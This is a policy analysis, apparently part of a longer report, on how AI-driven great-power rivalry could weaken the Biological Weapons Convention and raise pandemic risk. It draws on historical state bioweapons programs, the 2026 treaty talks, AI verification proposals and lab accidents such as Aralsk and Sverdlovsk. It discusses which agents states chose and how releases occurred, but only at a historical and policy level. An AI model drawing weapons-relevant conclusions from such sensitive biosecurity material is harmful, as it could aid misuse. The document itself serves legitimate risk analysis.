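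The Rhodesian program was small and crude. A few scientists and student volunteers did the work, according to Studies in Intelligence's *Dirty War* (2018), a review of Glenn Cross's history of the program. They mostly put commercial poisons, such as insecticide, into supplies meant for guerrillas, though they also used cholera. According to the review, Cross estimates that the program killed hundreds of people, while Carus (2018), in *Book Review*, thinks Cross is most comfortable with a figure of 1,500 to 2,500. The people who ran the program considered it a success.

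A large anthrax outbreak began in Rhodesia in 1978, and many people suspected the government of causing it. Cross concludes that it was almost certainly natural and that the war helped it spread, partly because veterinary services had collapsed. War makes natural outbreaks more likely and also makes people readier to blame the enemy for them, which adds to suspicion between states.

### South Africa

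South Africa considered an offensive program in the early 1970s and decided against it. Its generals had asked the state research council for "aggressive" agents, according to *The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Burgess and Purkitt, 2001). In 1974, J. Wynand de Villiers, a senior official at the council, estimated that a chemical and biological weapons industry would cost 500 million rand, then more than $500 million. He also warned that the Soviet Union was well armed with such weapons and would retaliate. The military shelved the idea, and by 1980 it had only one person working on the subject.

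South Africa's position became much worse in the mid-1970s. Angola and Mozambique became independent under communist governments in 1975, and Cuban troops stopped a South African offensive in Angola. In early 1976, the defense minister, P.W. Botha, warned parliament of a Soviet-led "total onslaught," and an uprising began in Soweto that June. Botha became prime minister in 1978, and in 1981 the military launched a chemical and biological weapons program called Project Coast.

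The long delay suggests that a shock doesn't lead straight to a program. The shock changed what South African leaders feared, but the program also needed a sympathetic government and someone to run it. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it. Gould (2006) argues in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* that Basson drove the program almost alone, under officers who supervised him so loosely that they could later deny knowing what he did. Because South Africa had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, officials hid the work in front companies instead of ending it.

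The external threat was real, but Gould and Folb (2002) conclude in *Project Coast* that the government chiefly wanted the program to deal with internal opposition, and that it meant most of the agents for assassination and crowd control. They found no evidence that the program produced anything except tear gas on a large scale for weapons. But some of the biological agents could have caused epidemics, and the book's preface mentions at least one attempt to infect a whole community. South Africa was also developing nuclear weapons at the time, but these would have been useless against opponents in its own cities.

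Burgess and Purkitt say political leaders approved plans for large-scale offensive use but never carried them out. Experts disagree about whether Project Coast was the most sophisticated program after the Soviet one or "pedestrian." Its known uses support the lower estimate, but they don't establish what its scientists could have done.

Threatened governments in both Rhodesia and South Africa adopted biological weapons against people who could not easily retaliate. De Villiers's warning about Soviet retaliation is evidence that a strong enemy can discourage a program as well as provoke one. A country that has just seen what an AI-enabled army can do might want a new weapon, but it would also have good reason not to give that army a pretext to attack.

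### The Gulf War as a test

The 1991 Gulf War is probably the closest precedent for a display of AI-enabled weapons. A US-led coalition with stealth aircraft, guided bombs and satellite navigation defeated one of the world's largest armies in about six weeks, with few losses. Any government that might fight the United States had reason to wonder how its own army would fare. If such shocks push states toward biological weapons, one would expect some to have started or expanded programs in the 1990s.

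No country is known to have started a biological weapons program in response to the 1991 Gulf War. All seven program starts that Poor Toulabi could date came before the war, the latest being Iraq's in 1985. China's best-known response was conventional: in 1993 it adopted a new military strategy for fighting high-technology wars.

The United States thinks the Russian, North Korean and Chinese biological weapons programs survived or might have survived. They all began long before the Gulf War, so their existence is weak evidence about the war's effects. The war might have led one of these governments to spend more on biological weapons, but there is too little public evidence to show that it did.

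Iraq and South Africa did drop their programs around this time. Iraq had lost the war and had UN inspectors in the country. Burgess and Purkitt attribute South Africa's decision to the end of the external threat, after a 1988 settlement to withdraw Cuban troops from Angola. The Gulf War had little to do with it. President F.W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of lethal agents in March 1990, four months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. He ordered the program dismantled in January 1993, as the country moved toward majority rule.

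The absence of new programs is some evidence against the shock argument, but it counts more against a large effect than a small one. Suppose the war badly frightened eight governments, and each then had a 30 percent chance of starting a program. The chance that none would do so is about 6 percent, so we can be fairly confident that the effect was smaller than that. If each had a 10 percent chance, none would start a program about 43 percent of the time. The Gulf War therefore can't rule out a modest effect, which would be enough to support the argument. The evidence would be weaker still if a small program went undiscovered.

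The overall fall in the number of programs is weaker evidence. Cross and Carus say that the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programs ended largely because of regime change. This fits Rhodesia and South Africa better than Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003, but none of the three programs ended because a secure government studied modern warfare and decided that it had no use for biological weapons. The Soviet Union also collapsed the same year as the Gulf War. Many governments lost an enemy, a patron or a source of money, so the frightening display of American power came just as other reasons for having a program were disappearing.

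An AI shock could come at a worse time than the Gulf War did, because the United States and China are now rivals and Russia is fighting in Europe. The Gulf War also left every nuclear deterrent intact, so American bombing could impress Russia and China without making them fear for their survival. AI that helped to find their mobile nuclear missile launchers would alarm them more than any guided bomb, because it could put their deterrents at risk.

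### How likely is a great power war?

In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, the researcher Stephen Clare puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. He counts wars that have at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side and cause at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A bloody border war between China and India would count, though it might not convince either country that its forces were useless.

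Clare notes that great powers have fought about two major wars per century for 500 years, or about a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the world had a 20 percent chance of avoiding one in the 80 years since 1945, so the long peace could be luck, or it could be due to nuclear weapons, trade or democracy. After allowing for the possibility that major wars have become rarer, Clare calculates a 45 percent chance of one by 2100. He converts this to 22 percent by 2050, though a constant yearly risk would give about 19 percent.

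He compares these figures with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between any of the four great powers | 2050 | About 30% | Clare's judgment |
| Conflict like a third world war | 2050 | 22% | Clare's adjusted historical rate |
| World war with more than 10 million deaths | 2050 | 20% | Metaculus, March 2023 |
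| United States against Russia | 2050 | 20% | Metaculus, June 2023 |
| United States against China | 2035 | 17% | Metaculus, June 2023 |
| China against India | 2035 | 19% | Metaculus, 2023 |

If the three wars between particular countries were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 46 percent. Clare's estimate of one in three is lower, which makes sense if the same crisis could cause more than one of them. These are informed guesses, and Clare's have varied. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which he wrote as poppinfresh (2022), gives a 35 percent chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100. That is close to one in three, but for a period 50 years longer. It also gives a 10 percent chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War.

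Clare thinks AI could make war more likely because a country that leads in it might gain an overwhelming economic, military or political advantage, and a rival might attack to prevent this. He considers an ability to track or disable nuclear weapons especially destabilizing, and he expects AI to speed up fighting, leaving less time to negotiate. But he also sees room for cooperation, and he doesn't separately estimate how much AI adds to the risk of war. Only that added risk belongs to the indirect route. For example, if the chance of war were 25 percent without AI and 30 percent with it, only the additional five percentage points would count.

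Clare is one of the few people to connect great power war directly to biological weapons. He suggests that fear of war could increase spending on them and make an accident more likely, or that a great power facing catastrophic defeat could release one in a last attempt to win. He doesn't quantify either possibility. In the 2022 post, he left the effects of tension short of war out of his model because he was too unsure of them. Tension might speed up work on dangerous weapons, but also on defenses.

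### Why wartime programs might stay small

A government at war needs usable weapons quickly. A large biological program would take years and compete for money with drones, missiles and shells, while a few scientists in an intelligence service cost almost nothing and can start with existing poisons. Rhodesia had little choice but to rely on a small team. A richer country might do the same if it were short of time.

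Small attacks are also easier to deny than large ones, which might bring nuclear retaliation. Cross and Carus think the most likely uses of biological weapons today are assassination, sabotage and attacks on an enemy's crops or livestock, probably before open fighting begins and alongside cyberattacks and disinformation. The victim might never realize it had been attacked. Cross and Carus also think COVID-19 has made governments even warier of contagious agents.

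Modern biological warfare also began with sabotage. Germany ran the first organized state campaign of biological sabotage in the First World War, and according to the history from NDU Press, the known attacks since 1945 have been essentially no more advanced. If an AI-driven war led a government to copy those attacks, the risk of a pandemic would hardly change.

Most of the small programs, however, belonged to weak governments or to security services hunting individual opponents. The great powers of the Second World War had more scientists, more money and several years of fighting, and Japan and the United States both built substantial programs. Nuclear weapons might now end such a war before a new biological program produced anything. The Soviet program, the largest of all, grew most during decades when the superpowers were hostile but never fought each other directly. A long AI rivalry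 that stopped short of war would give a government similar time to build a program.

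## How AI rivalry could weaken the treaty ban

A government that wanted biological weapons could leave the Biological Weapons Convention, or stay in and cheat. The treaty gives other members some ways to respond, but nearly all of these depend on governments cooperating, which AI rivalry could make harder.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty's central rule, which arms control specialists call the general purpose criterion, bans or permits a material according to its purpose. It extends the ban to pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, so new science can't make the prohibition itself obsolete.

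Article III forbids members to help anyone else get biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to enforce the ban at home. Article X is in tension with these rules because it obliges members to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that members have no agreed standard for meeting this obligation, so each decides what counts.

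A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V, privately or at a formal meeting open to all members. Under Article VI, it can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Treaty members promise to cooperate with an investigation, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto one. Russia could therefore block an investigation of itself, and either Russia or China could block one of North Korea.

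Countries face no penalty for skipping their voluntary annual declarations or filling them in badly. Members review the treaty about every five years and make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a change. No member has withdrawn. To do so, a country must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk.

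### Four ways the ban could weaken

A state could openly withdraw from the treaty, violate it in secret, or be caught violating it and go unpunished. The members could also fail to update the treaty's institutions as biology and AI change.

Open withdrawal is the least likely way for the ban to weaken. Because the treaty has no inspectors, staying in it hardly hinders a cheater, while leaving would prompt foreign intelligence services to look for laboratories. But frightened governments do leave disarmament treaties. In 2025, five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the ban on anti-personnel landmines. They wanted a weapon that their armies knew how to use and could deploy openly. A government would need similar confidence in biological weapons before it accepted the political consequences of withdrawing.

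The Soviet case shows that a state can secretly violate the ban on a large scale and face few consequences after admitting it. After Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visits to each other's laboratories, but the agreement broke down within a few years. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, argues that identifying a violator has downsides for the victim and other countries as well as for the violator. She expects a working system of penalties to take a long time to build.

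Failure to update the treaty would weaken the ban more slowly. The general purpose criterion keeps the prohibition current, but members have no standing body to tell them what new science makes possible and no agreed way to check each other's compliance.

### How rivalry has affected the treaty so far

The treaty is a product of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1971, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons, so the United States gave up little by agreeing to a ban. But rivalry limited what the two sides could agree on. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and negotiators dropped a British proposal to have the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons program after signing.

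Members had their best chance to add inspections in the second half of the 1990s, when relations between the great powers were unusually good. They spent those years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, another contributor to the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, says the Bush administration objected partly because it thought nobody could verify a ban on technology with so many peaceful uses.

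She thinks the administration missed the main benefit of inspections, which is that they can set back a weapons program without finding it. Even the threat of a visit can make a cheating state stop work, move it or destroy material. Living organisms are fragile, so each interruption may ruin some of them, and some of the staff's knowledge may be lost too.

The 2001 failure to agree on inspections is evidence against blaming the treaty's weakness on rivalry, because the United States was not worried at the time about losing a technology race to Russia or China. Less intense AI rivalry would remove one obstacle to inspections but leave others.

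Rivalry plainly caused the treaty dispute of 2022. A few months after invading Ukraine, Russia used both of the treaty's complaint procedures to accuse the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work. The formal consultation was only the second ever held under the treaty. The first, in 1997, concerned a Cuban claim that an American plane had spread a crop pest. The 2022 meeting ended without agreement, and Russia then became the first treaty member to take a complaint to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

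Russia got a hearing and persuaded almost nobody, which could be seen as a success for the treaty, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries more about the cumulative effect. Repeated false claims create confusion about what the United States is doing and lead people to question the treaty's value, and she thinks both results suit Russia. The next government to bring a complaint, perhaps a well-founded one, will also be using procedures that many diplomats now associate with propaganda.

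The treaty's review conference, held in Geneva at the end of that year, could not agree on the usual article-by-article declaration on the treaty, and Russia raised many of the objections. But it did set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said that this had broken a 21-year deadlock "against all odds," according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Members agreed to it during the worst crisis between Russia and the West in decades, which suggests that hostility makes agreement harder but not impossible.

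### The 2026 negotiations

The review conference had encouraged the working group to finish by the end of 2025, but the group did not. That December, the members' annual meeting lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda. The group then scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026, in February, August and December.

By February, members agreed that the 2027 review conference should create a further group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. Some said effective verification has to be legally binding, while others saw merit in adding voluntary measures. The United States wanted to limit the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises peaceful cooperation.

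At the start of the August session, which ran from the 17th to the 21st, delegates objected in public to wording they had accepted in private. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious." Small groups then made better progress, and by the end of the week members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. But the remaining text contained several of the hardest disputes, and agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole document fails.

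One disagreement was over transfer controls. Countries that export biological equipment and materials want to decide for themselves who gets them, because a shipment might help a weapons program. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. This disagreement is linked to an old argument about economic sanctions, which the drafts call "unilateral coercive measures." India and Norway led the talks on transfer controls, which CBW Events describes as probably the most challenging issue of all. Members settled one paragraph on restrictions by rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, but they left part of it open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes transfer controls as deeply contested after the session.

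Members got further with a proposed science and technology mechanism, a permanent system for expert advice. It would have a large review group, a smaller committee of up to 25 experts to write reports, and temporary groups for particular subjects. In August, members agreed that the experts would report every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference. They also settled most of the rules for appointing the committee.

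Such a mechanism would help against the indirect risk as well as the direct one. When a government hears that a rival's AI can design new viruses, it must now rely on its own intelligence agencies and the claims of the rival's companies. A panel that included scientists from both countries could tell both governments how much of the report was true, though not what the rival meant to do with the technology.

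Russia and Iran have objected most persistently in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and said the two countries would cooperate more fully in several forums, including this one. The United States also delayed progress by questioning references to legally binding verification and opposing letting bodies such as the European Union pay into a fund for cooperation. It was the only state to resist text on regional and gender balance among the experts.

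It also wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, principles for scientists' codes of conduct that a Chinese university developed with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. China had accepted a change from "endorse" to "acknowledge" but would not agree to remove the mention. The guidelines are voluntary and fairly uncontroversial, so this dispute over wording is a small but telling sign of how poorly the two countries get along in Geneva.

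The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on the 11th. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The annual meeting from 14 to 16 December should choose dates for the 2027 review conference, which would have to adopt any recommendations from the working group.

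Bencini remained optimistic in August but warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding" and several years of work might be wasted. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, doubts that many countries would pay for another four years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it does not cover developing or stockpiling them, so moving the talks there would make secret programs even harder to address.

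### What AI rivalry could add

There is little evidence so far that AI rivalry has damaged the treaty. Long before the AI race, the treaty had no inspectors, its enforcement was subject to a Security Council veto, and its members argued bitterly about exports. Russia and Iran are not leaders in that race, and the disputes in August were mostly about money, trade and procedure.

AI rivalry could easily worsen the argument about exports. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If it also restricted AI models for biology, or automated laboratory equipment, because they could help a weapons program, other countries would call this a breach of Article X and suspect that the real aim was to protect America's lead. Both sides might be partly right, since the same restriction could prevent misuse and hold back a competitor. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus,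 one aggrieved government could then block unrelated measures, including the science mechanism.

Rivalry would also make inspections harder to accept, because a biotechnology laboratory that runs on advanced AI has more secrets to protect from visitors.

Nathan Paxton, in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, makes one of the few direct arguments that competition over AI could change what governments believe about biological weapons. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about their rivals and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives talk of keeping China away from a technology that some of them say could end humanity. China might see this as a threat, even if the United States offers reassurances, and also revise its view of American intentions on bioweapons. Paxton presents this as a possibility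 and gives no evidence that Chinese officials have changed their view.

A government that expects rivals to cheat may put its effort into defense instead of the treaty. American officials are working on what they call a "denial defense," meant to make a biological attack pointless, according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. Kadlec said the United States complies with its treaty obligations but that its adversaries lack good faith. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that other countries could mistake biodefense run by the Pentagon for weapons work. She would improve detection and response through civilian health agencies. This approach would also protect people from natural outbreaks and look less threatening.

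### The American proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would organize international enforcement of the BWC, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust." Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, quickly endorsed the idea. The change of tone from both governments was surprising after the American rejection of 2001 and more than two decades of reluctance.

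*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about whether AI could verify compliance with the treaty. Fluegel suggested that Trump might keep supporting the BWC if it gave the United States a way to export its AI technology. This could work, but China might not like a plan to spread American AI through a disarmament treaty.

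Little has come of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 negotiations and instead explained its proposal at a lunchtime side event. Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, listed ways AI might help, such as assisting countries with their annual declarations, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and tracing the source of an outbreak. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. When someone from a nongovernmental organization asked how such a system could be tested and trusted, the speakers avoided the question.

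DiNanno later told the Senate that his department was trying to build a verification system, but more than a year after the speech, the United States has apparently not published a design for one. Its position in the August talks also did not suggest that it was eager for binding checks.

A modest role for AI in verification is sensible. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, AI can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to, but it could build trust by improving how they collect, compare and interpret information. Dozens of countries skip their annual declarations, and some of them have few officials to write one. Software could help draft the declarations, translate them and flag any that don't match what a country's scientists have published. NTI supports using AI to strengthen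 compliance and points to its own work applying machine learning to nuclear proliferation.

Finding secret programs is much harder, partly because they are so rare. Suppose software screens 10,000 laboratories, five of which do weapons work. If it catches 90 percent of the guilty laboratories and flags only 1 percent of the innocent ones, it will flag about 100 innocent laboratories and four or five guilty ones, so more than 95 percent of those flagged will be innocent. These numbers are invented, and real software might do better or worse. A list of about 105 laboratories would greatly help inspectors, who could visit them all, but without inspections nobody could prove or disprove the accusations.

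AI could also help states cheat. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that someone can use a system trained to spot anomalies to learn how to hide them. A state could use AI to conceal a violation or to fabricate health data, to disguise an outbreak or frame a rival for one. DiEuliis and colleagues expect some governments to reject AI-based checks because they worry about espionage, control of their data and software they can't examine.

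Those worries would be strongest between the United States and China. Neither is likely to accept an assessment of its laboratories made by the other's AI model. Both might accept a jointly built system if they could inspect its code and data, but neither government lets the other inspect its most advanced AI. During an intense rivalry, AI would therefore probably help most with clerical work and least with assessing the accusations that could lead a government to start its own program.

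### Is it the taboo or the weapon?

The effect of weakening the treaty depends on why so few states have biological weapons. Damage to the treaty could lead to more programs if the ban is what restrains states, but it could have little effect if governments don't find the weapons useful.

Michelle Bentley, also in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, credits a taboo. She says people find disease disgusting, consider its use as a weapon shameful, and regard biological weapons as an exceptional threat, worse than other ways of killing the same number of people. The BWC calls biological warfare "repugnant to the conscience of mankind." Some scholars explain the treaty as self-interest, arguing that countries that had given up the weapons or couldn't make them were trying to deny them to others. Bentley replies that the American diplomat James Leonard openly said the United States wanted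 to "get a norm" against biological weapons "on the books."

Bentley's main argument is that because experts disagree about whether biological weapons are useful in war, something other than a lack of usefulness must explain why states avoid them. This inference is hasty, because a general who merely doubts that a weapon will work may have reason enough to prefer another one. The taboo also failed to stop the Soviet Union, which expanded its program after signing a treaty that called such weapons repugnant. Bentley would say that states' efforts to hide such programs are a sign of the taboo, but a state that feared only sanctions, retaliation or a preventive attack would hide its program too.

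Cross and Carus instead credit the weapons' low military usefulness, and point out that recent challenges to the norm have not brought more programs. This is a fair point, but the challenges may have been too mild to test it. Russia accused others of breaking the ban, which implies that the ban matters. No major government has claimed a right to biological weapons. In March 2025, in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the ban "a fundamental cornerstone of global peace and security" (Rubio 2025). We don't know what would happen if leaders stopped talking this way.

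The two explanations lead to different expectations if AI rivalry seriously damages the treaty.

| | If a taboo restrains states | If low military value restrains states |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of programs** | Rises, perhaps after a long delay | Stays about the same |
| **Early warning sign** | Officials start to defend biological weapons in public | Military planners find a job that only biological weapons can do |
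| **Effect of a failed review conference** | Harmful if it makes violations seem normal | Small |
| **Best response** | Keep condemning the weapons and punish violators | Reduce the insecurity that makes states want them, and improve defenses |

The taboo and the weapons' limited usefulness probably both restrain states, but they may restrain different ones. A democracy whose scientists and voters would be horrified by a program has more than military reasons to avoid one. The taboo presumably has less effect on a government that already has a secret program. If the American accusations against Russia and North Korea are right, the weapons' limited usefulness may restrain those two states more than the taboo does, and damage to the treaty wouldn't make the weapons more useful.

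Under both explanations, states have more reason to avoid contagious weapons than non-contagious ones. Bentley thinks contagion adds to the disgust, and the analysts who doubt the weapons' usefulness doubt it most for diseases that could spread back to the attacker. A weaker treaty would therefore be more likely to revive programs for toxins and other non-contagious weapons than pandemic-capable programs, at least at first.

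The treaty may also restrain states by forcing violators to work in secret, which makes their programs less effective. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's studies of past programs found that when managers split up the work and kept teams apart to avoid detection, they also stopped scientists from learning from each other, which caused delays and failures. If the ban collapsed and governments could recruit openly and share results, existing programs might become more competent even if no new country started one.

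Working openly wouldn't guarantee that a weapons program succeeds. The American program began long before the treaty, drew on leading universities, lasted 27 years and cost an estimated $700 million, yet by her account it produced only a small arsenal of bombs. The Soviet program was illegal for its last 15 years or so and still grew enormous. But the BWC can impose the burden of secrecy without any inspectors, as long as governments still feel they have something to hide.

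## How a state program could cause a pandemic

The risk of a pandemic depends less on the number of state programs than on which agents they handle, how many people handle them and how careful those people are. A small program that makes poisons for assassins adds almost nothing to the risk, while one large program working on contagious viruses could raise it a great deal.

### What makes a program pandemic-capable

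A disease can cause a pandemic only if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. It also needs a population with little immunity, and it does far more damage if doctors have no vaccine or drug for it.

Few of the agents that states have chosen can spread this way. In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?*, Carl Shulman (2020) reviewed 33 diseases of people, animals and crops that the Soviet program reportedly studied. He found only two, smallpox and influenza, that could have kept spreading from person to person in the 1980s Soviet Union. Ebola is often fatal but usually spreads inefficiently, though the 2014 West African epidemic showed that this depends on local conditions. Shulman lists plague only in its bubonic form, which depends on rodents and fleas. Pneumonic plague passes directly between people, but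 antibiotics and isolation can usually stop it.

The American program was the second largest, and nothing Shulman lists in its stockpile could have caused a pandemic. He thinks a shortage of suitable pathogens explains this record better than a lack of interest does. Few natural diseases are both very deadly and very contagious, since humanity could not have survived many of them. The Soviet Union made smallpox by the ton and tried and failed to develop a vaccine-resistant strain. Ken Alibek, a Soviet defector, claimed that the Soviets wanted weapons with no cure, while the Americans preferred agents they could protect their own troops against. Some of Alibek's claims are doubtful, but the smallpox work alone shows that a state can want a contagious weapon.

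Cross and Carus note that so little information exists about Soviet plans for using biological weapons on the battlefield that the country may never have had a doctrine for them. This suggests that a government can build such weapons before deciding how to use them.

Smallpox would also be more dangerous now than it was then. Countries stopped routine vaccination after eradicating the disease, so most people alive today have no immunity. Some governments still keep stocks of vaccine.

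### From laboratory to outbreak

Nobody has shown that a weapons program ever caused a pandemic, but programs have released agents in several ways. Most of these agents could not spread far.

| Route | What has happened | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | The Soviet anthrax release of 1979 and, probably, the smallpox outbreak of 1971 | A pandemic that starts in a weapons program |
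| **Deliberate use** | Japanese attacks in China; smaller ones in Rhodesia | Release of an agent expected to spread worldwide |
| **Unauthorized release** | The American anthrax letters of 2001 | An insider who releases a contagious agent |
| **Use by a collapsing regime** | Iraq armed missiles in 1991 but did not launch them | A last act of revenge or retaliation |
| **Spread of staff, data or stocks** | The United States gave Japan's weapons scientists immunity from prosecution in exchange for their research data | Transfer of a contagious strain to another state |

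Shulman thinks a state would deliberately use a weapon likely to kill much of its own population only as an act of national suicide. He treats the rate of nuclear attacks as an upper limit on this risk. Nuclear-armed states have together gone about 500 country-years since 1945 without a nuclear attack, so the rate appears to be below one attack per country every several centuries. The comparison is useful but doesn't set a firm limit, because a government might hope to pass off an epidemic as natural, whereas everyone would know who had launched a nuclear missile. A fail-deadly deterrent is also meant to be used when a state has nothing left to lose.

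*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) collects 71 accidents and attacks. It reports that Rhodesian forces released cholera into rivers at least twice, and Manheim and Lewis worry that another government in an equally desperate crisis could make a similar choice. Cholera usually spreads through contaminated water, so it would not have threatened countries with good sanitation. The paper also counts Rhodesia's anthrax epidemic as an attack, which Glenn Cross disputes in his history of the program.

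The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators concluded that the sender was a researcher who had taken the bacteria from the American biodefense laboratory where he worked. He died before any trial. The case is good evidence that screening and military discipline don't reliably stop insiders, even in a defensive program. If the agent were contagious, one such person might be enough to start a pandemic.

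There is less precedent for a collapsing regime using biological weapons. Japan did not attack American cities with disease in 1945, and when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, nobody released what was left of the largest biological arsenal ever built. That is reassuring, but the Soviet Union was not facing a foreign invasion when it collapsed.

Stocks and staff can outlast a program. In the late 1980s, the Soviet military buried large quantities of anthrax on Vozrozhdeniye Island, its testing ground in the Aral Sea. The sea then shrank, and by 2001 the island had joined the mainland, and local people were going there to scavenge metal. More worryingly, in 2002 the CIA was following up an informant's claim that a Russian researcher might have given Iraq a smallpox strain in 1990, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox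 strain*. The claim remains unproven.

Experts disagree about whether accidents or deliberate attacks are the greater danger. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis leans toward deliberate misuse, whether by states, terrorists or lone individuals. He reasons that very few of the things that can go wrong in biology would be catastrophic, so someone trying to cause a catastrophe is more likely to do so than someone who makes a mistake. A weapons program can combine the two dangers, because its scientists might deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous and then accidentally let it escape. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program."

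### Smallpox in Aralsk, 1971

In August 1971, a 24-year-old fisheries scientist came home to Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people on the Aral Sea, after a research voyage and fell ill. Her nine-year-old brother caught it from her. Doctors took about six weeks to recognize the disease as smallpox, which had not appeared in the Soviet Union for a decade. Ten people caught it and three died, all of them unvaccinated and two of them babies. The authorities then vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city.

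The Soviet government kept the outbreak secret. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes the official medical report and an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a physician. The report suggested that the scientist had caught smallpox in a port, but she told Zelicoff that she never left the ship. He calculated that the ship was near Vozrozhdeniye Island about 13 days before she remembered falling ill, which matches the usual incubation period. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet chief sanitary physician, said in 2001 that a smallpox test on the island had infected her.

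This evidence does not prove that a weapons test caused the outbreak. She was recalling dates from 31 years earlier, and the official report puts the start of her illness several days before the date she gave. Burgasov wrongly said that everyone infected had died, and he had previously promoted a false story about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial. A test is still the most likely explanation. The main alternative is that smallpox came from Afghanistan, but it would have had to cross two Soviet republics without causing any reported cases.

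Zelicoff also suspected that the strain partly resisted the vaccine. Three of 25 contacts of one vaccinated patient fell ill, compared with one of 48 in similar households in Pakistan. But the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance, and mass vaccination helped end the outbreak.

If a test was the cause, one infection outside the program was enough to shut down a city, even though many residents had already been vaccinated. Secrecy made the outbreak harder to stop because local doctors had no reason to look for smallpox. Guillemin (2002) argues in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* that government secrecy can directly delay diagnosis in fatal epidemics.

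### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

The evidence about Sverdlovsk is much better. Workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machinery ran without it for several hours. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives the Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article mentioned as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

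Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but autopsies found that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the accident 13 years later. Manheim and Lewis consider it the only well-documented accident in a weapons program since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. They also mention an alleged virus release at Oblivskaya, Russia, in 1999 that hospitalized 69 people and killed six. Alibek claimed that accidents in a Chinese program caused two epidemics in the late 1980s, but *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) treats a Chinese laboratory release as speculation.

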